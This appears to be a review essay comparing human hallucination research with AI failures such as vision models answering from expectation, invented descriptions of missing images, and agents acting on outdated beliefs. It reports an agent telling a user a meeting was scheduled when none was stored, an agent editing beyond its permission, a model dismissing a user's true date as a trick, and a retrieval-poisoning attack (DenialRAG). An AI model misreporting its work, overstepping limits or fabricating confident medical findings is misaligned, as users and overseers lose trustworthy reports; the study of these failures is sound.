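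Buck and colleagues treat a strong prior as slow learning, since someone who learns slowly keeps an expectation despite contrary evidence. By itself, slow learning failed both tests, because if signals occur half the time and a person starts out expecting that, slow learning just preserves a correct expectation. It does harm only if the person starts with a wrong one. Suppose they start out expecting signals 70% of the time and correct a fixed fraction of their error after each trial. With a fraction of 0.1, they expect signals about 50% of the time after 50 trials. With 0.005, they still expect them about 66% of the time.

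This result doesn't refute the strong-prior account. Guillermo Horga co-wrote both the 2018 review and the modelling study. In the checkerboard experiment, the strength of the prior meant its weight in each percept, which was separate in the model from the speed of learning. But the simulations do show that "strong priors cause hallucinations" is incomplete without an account of where the wrong expectation comes from. Noisy senses weren't a complete explanation either, because they made false reports more confident without making reports of a signal more common.

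The third requirement was a link to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Brain imaging has repeatedly linked higher dopamine activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, to more severe psychotic symptoms, and drugs that block dopamine there reduce those symptoms. A mouse study by Schmack and colleagues (2021) gives evidence of cause and effect. They trained mice to indicate whether they had heard a tone in noise, and measured each mouse's confidence by how long it would wait for its reward. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the striatum, the mice made more confident reports of tones that had not been played. But several of the mechanisms in the table could explain this effect.

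### Noisy speech, spiders and faces

Three studies from 2026 tested larger or more varied groups. Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, tested whether the source of an expectation matters. In their second experiment, 98 people heard a badly distorted word and either typed a guess or saw a word that a speech recognition program had supposedly guessed. They then heard a word five more times, each time more clearly. People's own guesses were correct only 6% of the time, so the researchers often turned the typed word into distorted speech and played that instead. As a result, both kinds of guess matched the word people then heard about half the time.

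People with higher CAPS scores held on longer to their own wrong guesses. But the program's wrong guesses didn't influence them detectably more or less than other people, and they benefited less from the program's correct guesses. If they gave too much weight to expectations in general, both kinds of guess from the program would have influenced them more. The effect for their own guesses was also small. On a scale from −1 (repeating the guess) to +1 (reporting the word actually played), a person one standard deviation higher in CAPS score was only about 0.04 closer to their own guess. People more prone to delusions showed a similar difference, so the effect isn't specific to hallucinations. Some people may also have been reluctant to retract an answer they had typed.

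In the checkerboard experiment, the expectation came from outside, yet voice-hearers gave it more weight. Batkovskyte and colleagues point out that all priors are internal in some sense, because people form them from earlier experience. A learned association between a picture and a tone may be more like a person's own guess than like a word that a fallible program shows on a screen. This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test.

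Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, repeated the tone experiment online with 447 people, replacing the checkerboard with pictures of spiders or flowers. They thought a threatening picture might either strengthen the association or distract people from the tone. Overall, the type of picture made no difference. In the spider version, people with a stronger fear of spiders seemed to report hearing more tones that weren't played in the early and middle blocks, then fewer in the later ones. Martin and colleagues suggest that fear sped up both learning and unlearning. That explanation, too, came after the results, and the interaction it is based on was barely significant ($p$ = 0.0498).

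The study strengthens the evidence for the original finding. Hallucination-prone people more often reported hearing tones that weren't played, were more confident in those reports and had a higher fitted $\nu$, whichever pictures they saw. Hallucination-proneness was unrelated to the ability to detect faint tones, which is evidence against poor hearing as the explanation. But the standardized effect on $\nu$ was only 0.125, which corresponds to 1–2% of the variation in $\nu$ between people.

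In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested more than 800 adolescents and young adults, many of them at high risk of psychosis. Participants saw stark black-and-white images of faces, upright and upside down, and heard sentences distorted enough to be hard to recognize as speech. Those who reported more faces in the upside-down images also reported more speech, with a correlation of 0.33. A combined score correlated at 0.23 with interviewers' ratings of psychotic symptoms, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. Of the five kinds of symptoms, only unusual perceptions were still associated with the score after accounting for the others.

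This study is large enough that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, and the high-risk group also scored higher than young people with other psychiatric conditions. But every image contained a face and every recording contained speech, so the people who reported more of them were right more often. The researchers also did not try to change or measure what anyone expected, so a strong prior for faces and voices is only one possible reason for the result. People who have had schizophrenia for a long time tend to report fewer faces in such images, which Pokorny and colleagues attribute to a separate difficulty in putting the parts of an image together.

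### Hearing a tone or only reporting one

All these tasks depend on what people report, and someone can say "yes" without having heard anything. Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing such answers, separates sensitivity, which is how well the answers distinguish a tone from its absence, from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before saying "yes". Voice-hearers in the checkerboard experiment had a lower criterion. In the spider study, fear was associated with changes in the criterion, not in sensitivity.

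A low criterion doesn't show whether perception has changed. In the model by Buck and colleagues, let $s$ be the expected probability of a tone, $e$ the probability suggested by the sound alone, and $r$ the expected probability that answering "yes" will bring a reward. The model answers "yes" if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{r}{1-r} \ge 1$$

Suppose the sound suggests a tone with probability $e = 0.35$. With $s = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, the product is 1.26 and the answer is "yes". Swapping $s$ and $r$ changes neither the product nor the answer, but it does change the percept, which combines only $s$ and $e$. The probability of a tone in the percept falls from 56% to 35%, so a person with the swapped values says "yes" although a tone seems unlikely to them.

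Powers and colleagues reply that, in their model, the groups differed in perception but not in the response stage. But the parameter they compared for the response stage was decision noise, which makes answers more random without favouring "yes" or "no". A habit of answering "yes" could therefore have raised the fitted weight of the expectation instead of the decision noise.

Their brain scans are better evidence, since a habit of pressing "yes" wouldn't obviously activate the areas that respond to tones. But activity in those areas also sometimes rises by itself, and white noise sometimes resembles a tone by chance. People are more likely to report a tone when either happens, whatever they expect. The scans are therefore stronger evidence that people heard something than that an expectation caused it.

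Pokorny and colleagues checked for a habit of answering "yes" by asking whether each reported face was a man's or a woman's, and an adult's or a child's. The association with symptoms remained after they adjusted for the accuracy of these answers, but they write that they can't fully rule out a response bias.

A person who says "yes" only out of habit should be less sure of having heard a tone, so many researchers treat confident false reports as the closest laboratory equivalent of a hallucination. But in simulations by Buck and colleagues, an initial bias about rewards produced confident false reports, as did an initial bias about signals, because the model's confidence in a decision includes the expected reward. Most existing tasks can't separate the two biases because they either reward only correct answers or give no rewards.

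Buck and colleagues propose a task that independently varies how often a signal occurs and how often saying "yes" earns extra reward. An ongoing study suggests that people can do this task. If expecting tones, rather than the extra reward for "yes", led hallucination-prone people to report more tones that weren't there, the case for a change in perception would be much stronger.

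## Do neural networks report what they expect instead of what they are shown?

AI researchers use "hallucination" for almost any false statement that a network makes with confidence, including invented citations and descriptions of objects that aren't in a picture. Often the network's input contained no evidence that could have corrected the error, so the resemblance to human hallucination is limited. It is closest when the input contradicts something the network learned in training and the network answers from its training anyway.

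### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A vision-language model combines two networks. A vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model takes these together with a question and produces an answer. The language model has learned from its training text that dogs have four legs, so "four" is a very probable answer even without the picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) measures such expectations by having models fill in a missing word from the text alone and comparing that word with their answer when they also get the image.

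Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of familiar things with slight alterations that contradict expectations, and asked neutral questions about them, such as how many legs an animal has. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the altered images they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest.

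| Test images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos with an altered element | 6% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26% |
| Optical illusions, about half altered to reverse the answer | 51% |

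The illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would also score about 50%. Without the illusions, the average score is 11%. Vo and colleagues created the grids for the test, so no model could have memorized them, but 56% of the wrong answers still matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

The evidence in the picture does reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. A similar classifier at the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, because it almost always answered "four".

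But some of the failure is an inability to count. The same small model could tell four rectangles from five only 66% of the time, although there is no usual number of rectangles to expect. In another experiment, models were given two labelled examples and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With this help, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so most of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

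### Whether "four" is a reasonable answer

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) likens small open models to biased Bayesian observers. Suppose an unbiased observer knows that one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs and that its visual evidence is right 95% of the time. If a picture seems to show five legs, the odds that it does rise by a factor of 19, from 1:999 to about 1:53. The observer should still answer "four", with 98% confidence.

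A warning that half the pictures are altered should change this, because the same visual evidence would then make five legs 95% probable. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The warning should have removed most of the expectation's influence, but average accuracy on altered images rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

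One counting test uses 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and a version with a different number of ears, wheels or other parts. Most of the counts are small. The models tested include some from mid-2026, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images, and 77% of their errors on the altered ones gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 97%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the much smaller open model Gemma-4-31B got 65%. Missing parts were harder than extra ones, with models giving the usual number about two thirds of the time when an edit removed something and 22% to 36% of the time when it added something.

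People scored 97.5% on the altered images, but this figure is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 people per image. If each person were independently right only 70% of the time, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the expected answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the trigger seems to be recognizing the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to count raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points, and artificially increasing the models' attention to the relevant parts added 3.3. The last figure is a best case, because the researchers already knew where the parts were and chose the best setting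 for each model. These gains are all small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images.

Some developers have made much more progress than others on the original test. Vo and colleagues measured a score of 31% for GPT-5. A table in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, from early 2026, lists 77% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models had much closer scores on most other visual tests in the table, so general ability doesn't explain the spread. Neither source includes the strongest models of late 2026.

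A model can also perceive an image correctly and apply the wrong expectation to it. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed 14 models the final positions of four abstract strategy games and stated either the usual rule or its inverse. The image is the same in both cases, so a model that keeps to the usual rule when given the inverse has applied the wrong rule rather than misperceived the board. Alam calls this "semantic fixation".

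### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

A model that is asked about a picture it was not given has only its expectations to answer from. It should say that it received no picture, but it often describes one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

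A Kalman filter's uncertainty estimate grows when it receives no readings. These answers gave no sign of added uncertainty, so a user whose upload had failed might not notice. The expectations were also biased towards illness. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. Diagnoses of illness outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and they included melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment.

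Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks after Asadi and colleagues removed the images. This doesn't prove that the models ignore images when they have them, because many of the questions give away the answer and luck helps with multiple-choice ones. To show how much the questions can give away, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark.

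GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess, although it had the same information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. They call the resulting descriptions mirages, and reserve "hallucination" for false details added to a real input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that mirages leave a recognizable trace in a model's internal activity, and that two separate mechanisms produce it.

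### Memory against a document

Many systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents can be newer or more accurate than what the model learned in training, but they can also be wrong.

To test how a model handles a conflict between its memory and a document, researchers usually ask it a question without a document first. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, such as that the capital of France is London. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) calls the first answer the model's prior and the second its posterior. In that paper's own test, however, the model can already see the document when asked for its remembered answer, so that answer may not reflect memory alone.

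Studies have differed on whether language models favor their memorized answers or a document that contradicts them. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which models tended to keep their memorized answers, and later work in which they favored the document if it was coherent. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, helped explain the difference by altering correct documents by varying amounts. Models were more likely to adopt a false statement when they had low confidence in their own answer, and less likely when the statement was far from the truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same general pattern, with models relying on memory for well-known facts and on the document when their confidence is low.

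This roughly follows Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two possible answers and documents are right nine times in ten. If a model is 60% sure of its own answer, a contrary document should make the document's answer 86% probable. If the model is 99% sure, the document's answer should reach only 8%. Keeping the remembered answer is a mistake in the first case and correct in the second, so how often a model keeps its answer when a document contradicts it doesn't by itself measure a fault.

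*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports results that fit this picture less well. Models were more resistant to a document when the fact in question could change over time or was disputed. This was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of how well known the fact was. One would expect the opposite, because a model should be less sure of such facts and a document should change its answer more easily. These are also the facts for which a current document is most useful.

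*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites evidence that whether a model follows a text or its own memory also depends on how certain the text sounds. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), models often follow a document that is coherent and sounds authoritative, though newer models may check it more against their memory. The paper describes an attack designed to get around that check. The planted document names the correct answer and argues that it is wrong, which gives the model a reason to dismiss its memory.

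In some tasks, a model should follow the supplied text even when the text contradicts its learned knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies models that grade answers against a reference supplied by the user. When the reference contradicted a model's knowledge, that knowledge could cause the model to grade answers incorrectly.

### Disbelief about the date

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model rejected the date, repeatedly dismissed his proofs and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information,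 it accepted the date and apologized. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with language models about who held political office.

These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but the expectation was clearly bad. A model released in November 2025 could not have public users in 2024, so it should have given that year almost no probability. The end of the training data is a poor estimate of the present because developers need months to finish a model, and people then use it for months or years.

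The suspicion of trickery also made the mistake harder to correct, because any proof offered by a user who may be lying may be fake. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter post, gives a related example. When the writer asked Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events, the model thought it should treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, according to a summary of its reasoning. A model that reasons this way can read any number of articles from 2025 without changing its mind about the year.

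### Comparing answers with and without the input

If a model relies too much on its expectations, one remedy is to run it twice, once with the picture or document and once without. The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows what the input contributed, and contrastive decoding amplifies it. For each possible next word $w$, it computes

$$\text{score}(w) = (1+\alpha)\log p(w \mid \text{with input}) - \alpha \log p(w \mid \text{without input})$$

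and then turns the scores back into probabilities. The setting $\alpha$ determines the strength of the correction, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a model gives "four" legs a probability of 99% and "five" 1% without the picture, and 85% and 15% with it. The model would normally answer "four", even though the picture made "five" fifteen times as probable. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected probability of "five" is about 76%.

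By Bayes' rule, the log probability with the input is the log prior plus the log likelihood, apart from a constant. Substituting this into the formula leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the log likelihood by $1+\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ the method counts the input twice. This is useful if the model was giving the input half the weight it deserved, but if the weight was already right, the input now gets too much and a false document becomes more persuasive.

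Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced a version for documents, called context-aware decoding, in 2023 and reported that it improved the factual accuracy of the LLaMA model's summaries by 14.3%. A summary is meant to be faithful to the document, even if the document is wrong. For open questions, where the document's errors matter, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that methods of this general kind are slow and tend to defer too much to fluent text.

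### World models that learn to predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Some agents also learn a world model, so that they can practise on simulated experience. The Dreamer agents are the best-known example. Their world model, a recurrent state-space model, keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what has happened so far. At each step it computes the current state in two ways:

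$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The agent has a learned prior, which uses prediction alone, and a learned posterior, which also uses the new observation $x_t$. It acts on the posterior when it has observations and uses the prior for simulated practice.

Training rewards the model for states from which it can reconstruct the observation, and penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. In DreamerV3, this penalty has two parts. One trains the predictor to predict the posterior better, which is ordinary learning. The other makes the posterior easier to predict, which the model can easily do by leaving out whatever is new in the observation.

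A simplified version with normal curves shows the danger. Let $x$ be the predicted value and $y$ the observation, with variances $P$ and $R$ as in the thermometer example, and let training choose the state $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{(y-z)^2}{2R} + \beta\,\frac{(z-x)^2}{2P}$$

The first term measures how badly the state fits the observation. If both curves have variance $P$, the second is the divergence from the prediction, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The solution is the usual update with a gain of $P/(P+\beta R)$. At $\beta = 1$, this is the Kalman gain, and a reading of 26 moves an expectation of 20 to 21.2. At $\beta = 100$, the estimate moves only to 20.015, as if the variance of the expectation were a hundred times smaller. If the penalty is too heavy, the model learns not to use the observation, and it will still not use it after training ends.

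As a safeguard, DreamerV3 keeps the penalty constant when the divergence is below 1, so small corrections don't increase it. In the example, corrections of up to 1.41 degrees would add no penalty, and the estimate would reach 21.41 degrees even at $\beta = 100$. The real system is more complicated, partly because its states are categories instead of single numbers, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains.

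### Using surprise to reject bad sensor data

The divergence between posterior and prior also measures how surprising an observation is. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, 2025) used it to protect simulated cars and robots from faulty sensors. For agents with several sensors, their method looks for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. In a driving simulator, they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, flicker or delays, always leaving at least one intact. As more sensors failed, agents using this method generally scored higher than the alternatives.

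For an agent with one camera, the method rejects an image if its error score is at least five standard deviations from the normal average. The agent then continues on prediction alone. On a four-lane driving task, the method scored highest for every type of corruption. Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied it to Cosmos, a video-generation model, and a quality score for videos made from corrupted input rose from 0.755 to 0.810.

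These results show resistance to bad data, but real events can be just as surprising. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) uses the same kind of prediction error to detect abrupt changes made to simulations in which a trained DreamerV3 agent is acting, such as a sideways push on a landing spacecraft. Zollicoffer and colleagues themselves write that an AI system cannot know which part of an observation is noise and which is information it should act on.

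How serious this is depends on what the rejection score compares. If only one of a car's cameras can see a pedestrian step into the road, the least surprising combination of sensors may be the one without that camera. The single-camera driving method is safer in this respect, because its score ignores the history and measures only how well the model can reproduce the image. An image in which a familiar car suddenly appears should pass, though one with an unfamiliar object might not. The version for Cosmos compares each frame with one predicted from the frame before, so any abrupt change makes the new frame more likely to be rejected.

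While an agent rejects images, its predicted state can drift away from the real one. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore realign the state when the agent next accepts an image. As with a tracker's validation gate, this works only if the agent eventually accepts a correct image.

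## Why do language-model agents keep acting on outdated beliefs?

A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and some agents also store notes for later conversations. They form beliefs that are true at the time, such as that a drawer is empty, that the user cycles to work or that a tool expects a certain command. Belief inertia is when an agent keeps such a belief after the world has changed, and it often happens even though the evidence of the change is in the text the agent is reading. These agents are usually relying on their own recent history, whereas the vision models that counted four legs on a five-legged dog relied on general knowledge from training.

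### A knife in plain view

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied belief inertia in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent perceives only through text. In their opening example, an agent needs a knife and receives an observation that there is one on the table in front of it. The agent then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. The researchers found such oversights in most failed attempts, both by agents that only had instructions and by agents trained for the task.

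To find out when the belief goes wrong, they had to measure it at moments when the agent writes nothing about it. They stop the agent, add a yes-or-no question such as whether the key is in the box, and compare the scores (logits) that the model gives "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions favour one answer whatever has happened, so they subtract the same comparison made without any history:

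$$\beta = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\big]$$

In this formula, $h$ is the history, $q$ is the question and $\ell$ is a score. If "yes" scores 3 higher than "no" without the history but only 1 higher with it, $\beta$ is −2, because the history has moved the model toward "no". Wang and colleagues reverse the sign when the true answer is "no", so that a positive value always means a correct belief. To check the probe, they compared its answers with the agent's next line of reasoning in 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the reasoning implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes".

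They then took 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked an observation, and measured the relevant belief at three moments. Before the agent chose its action, the belief was close to zero, meaning it was weak. After the agent had chosen but before it received the result, the belief was strong and wrong. The observation moved it slightly in the right direction, but on average it stayed wrong. Acting made the belief more certain before there was any evidence for it, whereas a Kalman filter normally becomes less certain when it predicts the effect of a movement.

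Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, so a wrong belief at the last moment was almost guaranteed. The timing is more informative because it shows that the error was already present when the observation arrived. The experiment can't show how often agents form a wrong expectation and then correct it.

In the same cases, the researchers also added a description of the true state to the agent's history. The measured belief became correct on average and success rates rose markedly, so the agents could do the tasks once they had the right belief. Some of the improvement may have come from details in the description other than the overlooked fact.

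### Estimate, verify, update

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent write three things before it chooses an action: what it expected its last action to produce, how the observation compares with that expectation, and a revised summary of the situation. The agent carries forward this summary and a list of past actions instead of the full record of what it has read. The verification step is a written version of the innovation, the difference between observation and prediction. But the model has already seen the observation when it writes down its expectation, so it could adjust the expectation to fit.

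The table gives success rates on tasks of kinds that the trained agents had not practised.

| Model and method | Test | Without EVU | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasons before each action | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasons before each action | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | ScienceWorld | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert examples | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |
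| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, received EVU only as instructions and gained 3.3 percentage points on average. In the first row, the gain amounts to three more tasks out of 134, which could easily be luck. The models trained to use EVU gained 10.4 points on average, but they have 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people now use as agents. These results don't show how much a leading model would gain from the same training.

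EVU seems to do more than make the model write longer outputs. When Wang and colleagues instead had DeepSeek reflect on its work several times, it wrote more text than with EVU and had a success rate of 46.3% on ALFWorld. For one of the small models, EVU reduced the total text per task by about a quarter, because the summary is shorter than the history it replaces.

### Remarks that make a memory false

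In ALFWorld, the contradicting observation is explicit and recent. An assistant that remembers its user for months has a harder problem, because people rarely announce that something they once said is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one false without mentioning it. The two remarks are in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of which is unrelated to either remark.

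In half of the scenarios, both remarks are about the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg, and the assistant has to infer that they no longer cycle.

Each scenario comes with three questions. One is direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another is based on the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last is a practical request that mentions neither remark, such as a commuting plan for the week. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for scenarios with two remarks about the same fact, and the second is for scenarios where a change to one fact affects another.

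| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

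Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without a special memory system. When asked directly, it nearly always recognized that a user had moved, but it still accepted the old address in 70% of questions that presupposed it. That figure probably overstates belief inertia, because the model may be deferring to the user rather than holding on to an old belief. For example, if a question begins by saying that the user cycles every day, that is the newest statement in the conversation and some evidence that the user is cycling again. The practical requests are a cleaner test because they don't mention the old fact.

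Some of the scenarios also depend on uncertain inferences. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user might be on holiday. A careful assistant would ask whether the user had moved, and one that hesitates to discard the memory isn't obviously wrong.

CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, checks its stored entries when a new remark arrives. It uses a language model to classify them as still valid, in need of replacement or now uncertain, and it also checks related parts of the user's life. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the combination still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests.

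### Whether newer models do better

The original STALE tests used models from early 2026 or before. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, reran the benchmark in November with six ways of storing memory. STALE was one of the study's five performance benchmarks, and none of the six methods came first on all five. They used their own instructions and grading, so we can't tell from their scores how much models have improved since the spring. In *TRACE* (2026), CUPMem reached 82% and 90% on two small groups of STALE scenarios, but it used about two million tokens per scenario, more than ten times the length of the longest histories in the original test.

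Related tests suggest that newer models still have trouble acting on changes they recognize. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on questions for which the user's stored memories conflicted. The models were better at recognizing and describing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user about it.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models in any of these studies as programming agents. It let each agent work on a software problem, saved the agent's state partway through, and continued from two copies. In one copy nothing changed, and in the other a colleague edited the code, a tool changed or the requirements were revised. All 17 agents did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 67% without a change and 25% with one, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 62%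 and 18%.

The test covered 12 kinds of change. For two of them, outdated evidence and altered tools or sessions, none of the 17 agents succeeded in both copies. But the standard was strict. An agent had to pass every check, and some checks required it to consult the current state again before editing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's edits passed the original tests, but it failed because it had not consulted the current state again and had edited more than it was allowed to. The changed copies also involve more work, though Huang and colleagues confirmed that each scenario had at least one valid solution.

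### Tools that stop working during a session

A simpler experiment changes only which tools work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of tools that all do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and the others return a failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B works until turn 40. Ye then continued each run in three ways, with group B still working, with group A working again, and with group C working for the first time.

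The table shows how often agents completed their turns after that point, over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

An agent was right to avoid group C until turn 40, since those tools had never worked. After that, every failure of the other groups was evidence that it should try C again. GPT-5.5 did best largely because it usually called tools from several groups on each turn. When only C worked, it still made about a quarter of its calls to C, so it completed the work without settling on a new belief about which tools to use.

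Ye then told the agents to keep using whichever tool had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro always included group C when it was the only one that worked, whereas before they had left it out on 18% and 36% of turns. MiMo-V2.5 left it out more often than before (44%, up from 34%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still left it out on 52% of turns, down from 61%. The weaker models therefore had trouble even when given the right rule.

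Agents can also keep using a source after recognizing that it is failing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, and in some runs the search tool stopped working partway through. Agents often wrote that the latest result hadn't helped, but rarely stopped searching in response.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable observations and changing conditions. The four strongest models won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the size of the grid. The researchers attribute some failures to agents that settled on a theory about the rules too early and didn't revise it. But the game had all these difficulties at once, so the win rates don't show how much outdated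 beliefs contributed to the losses. These models' wins also took 23 to 85 steps on average, and the agent's own abilities didn't change until step 100.

### When experience makes an agent worse

In Ye's experiment, a tool that has stopped working returns an error. Some real services instead accept an outdated request and ignore the parts they don't recognize. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task and mail services that behave this way. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The field's name then changes to "guests". When the agent schedules the next meeting, the tool description in front of it lists the new name, but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request and stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

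Xu and colleagues compared agents new to a service with agents that had already used it. When the documentation left out a detail, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, new agents succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with experience of the current version in 100%, and agents with experience of the earlier version in 23%. With complete documentation, new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

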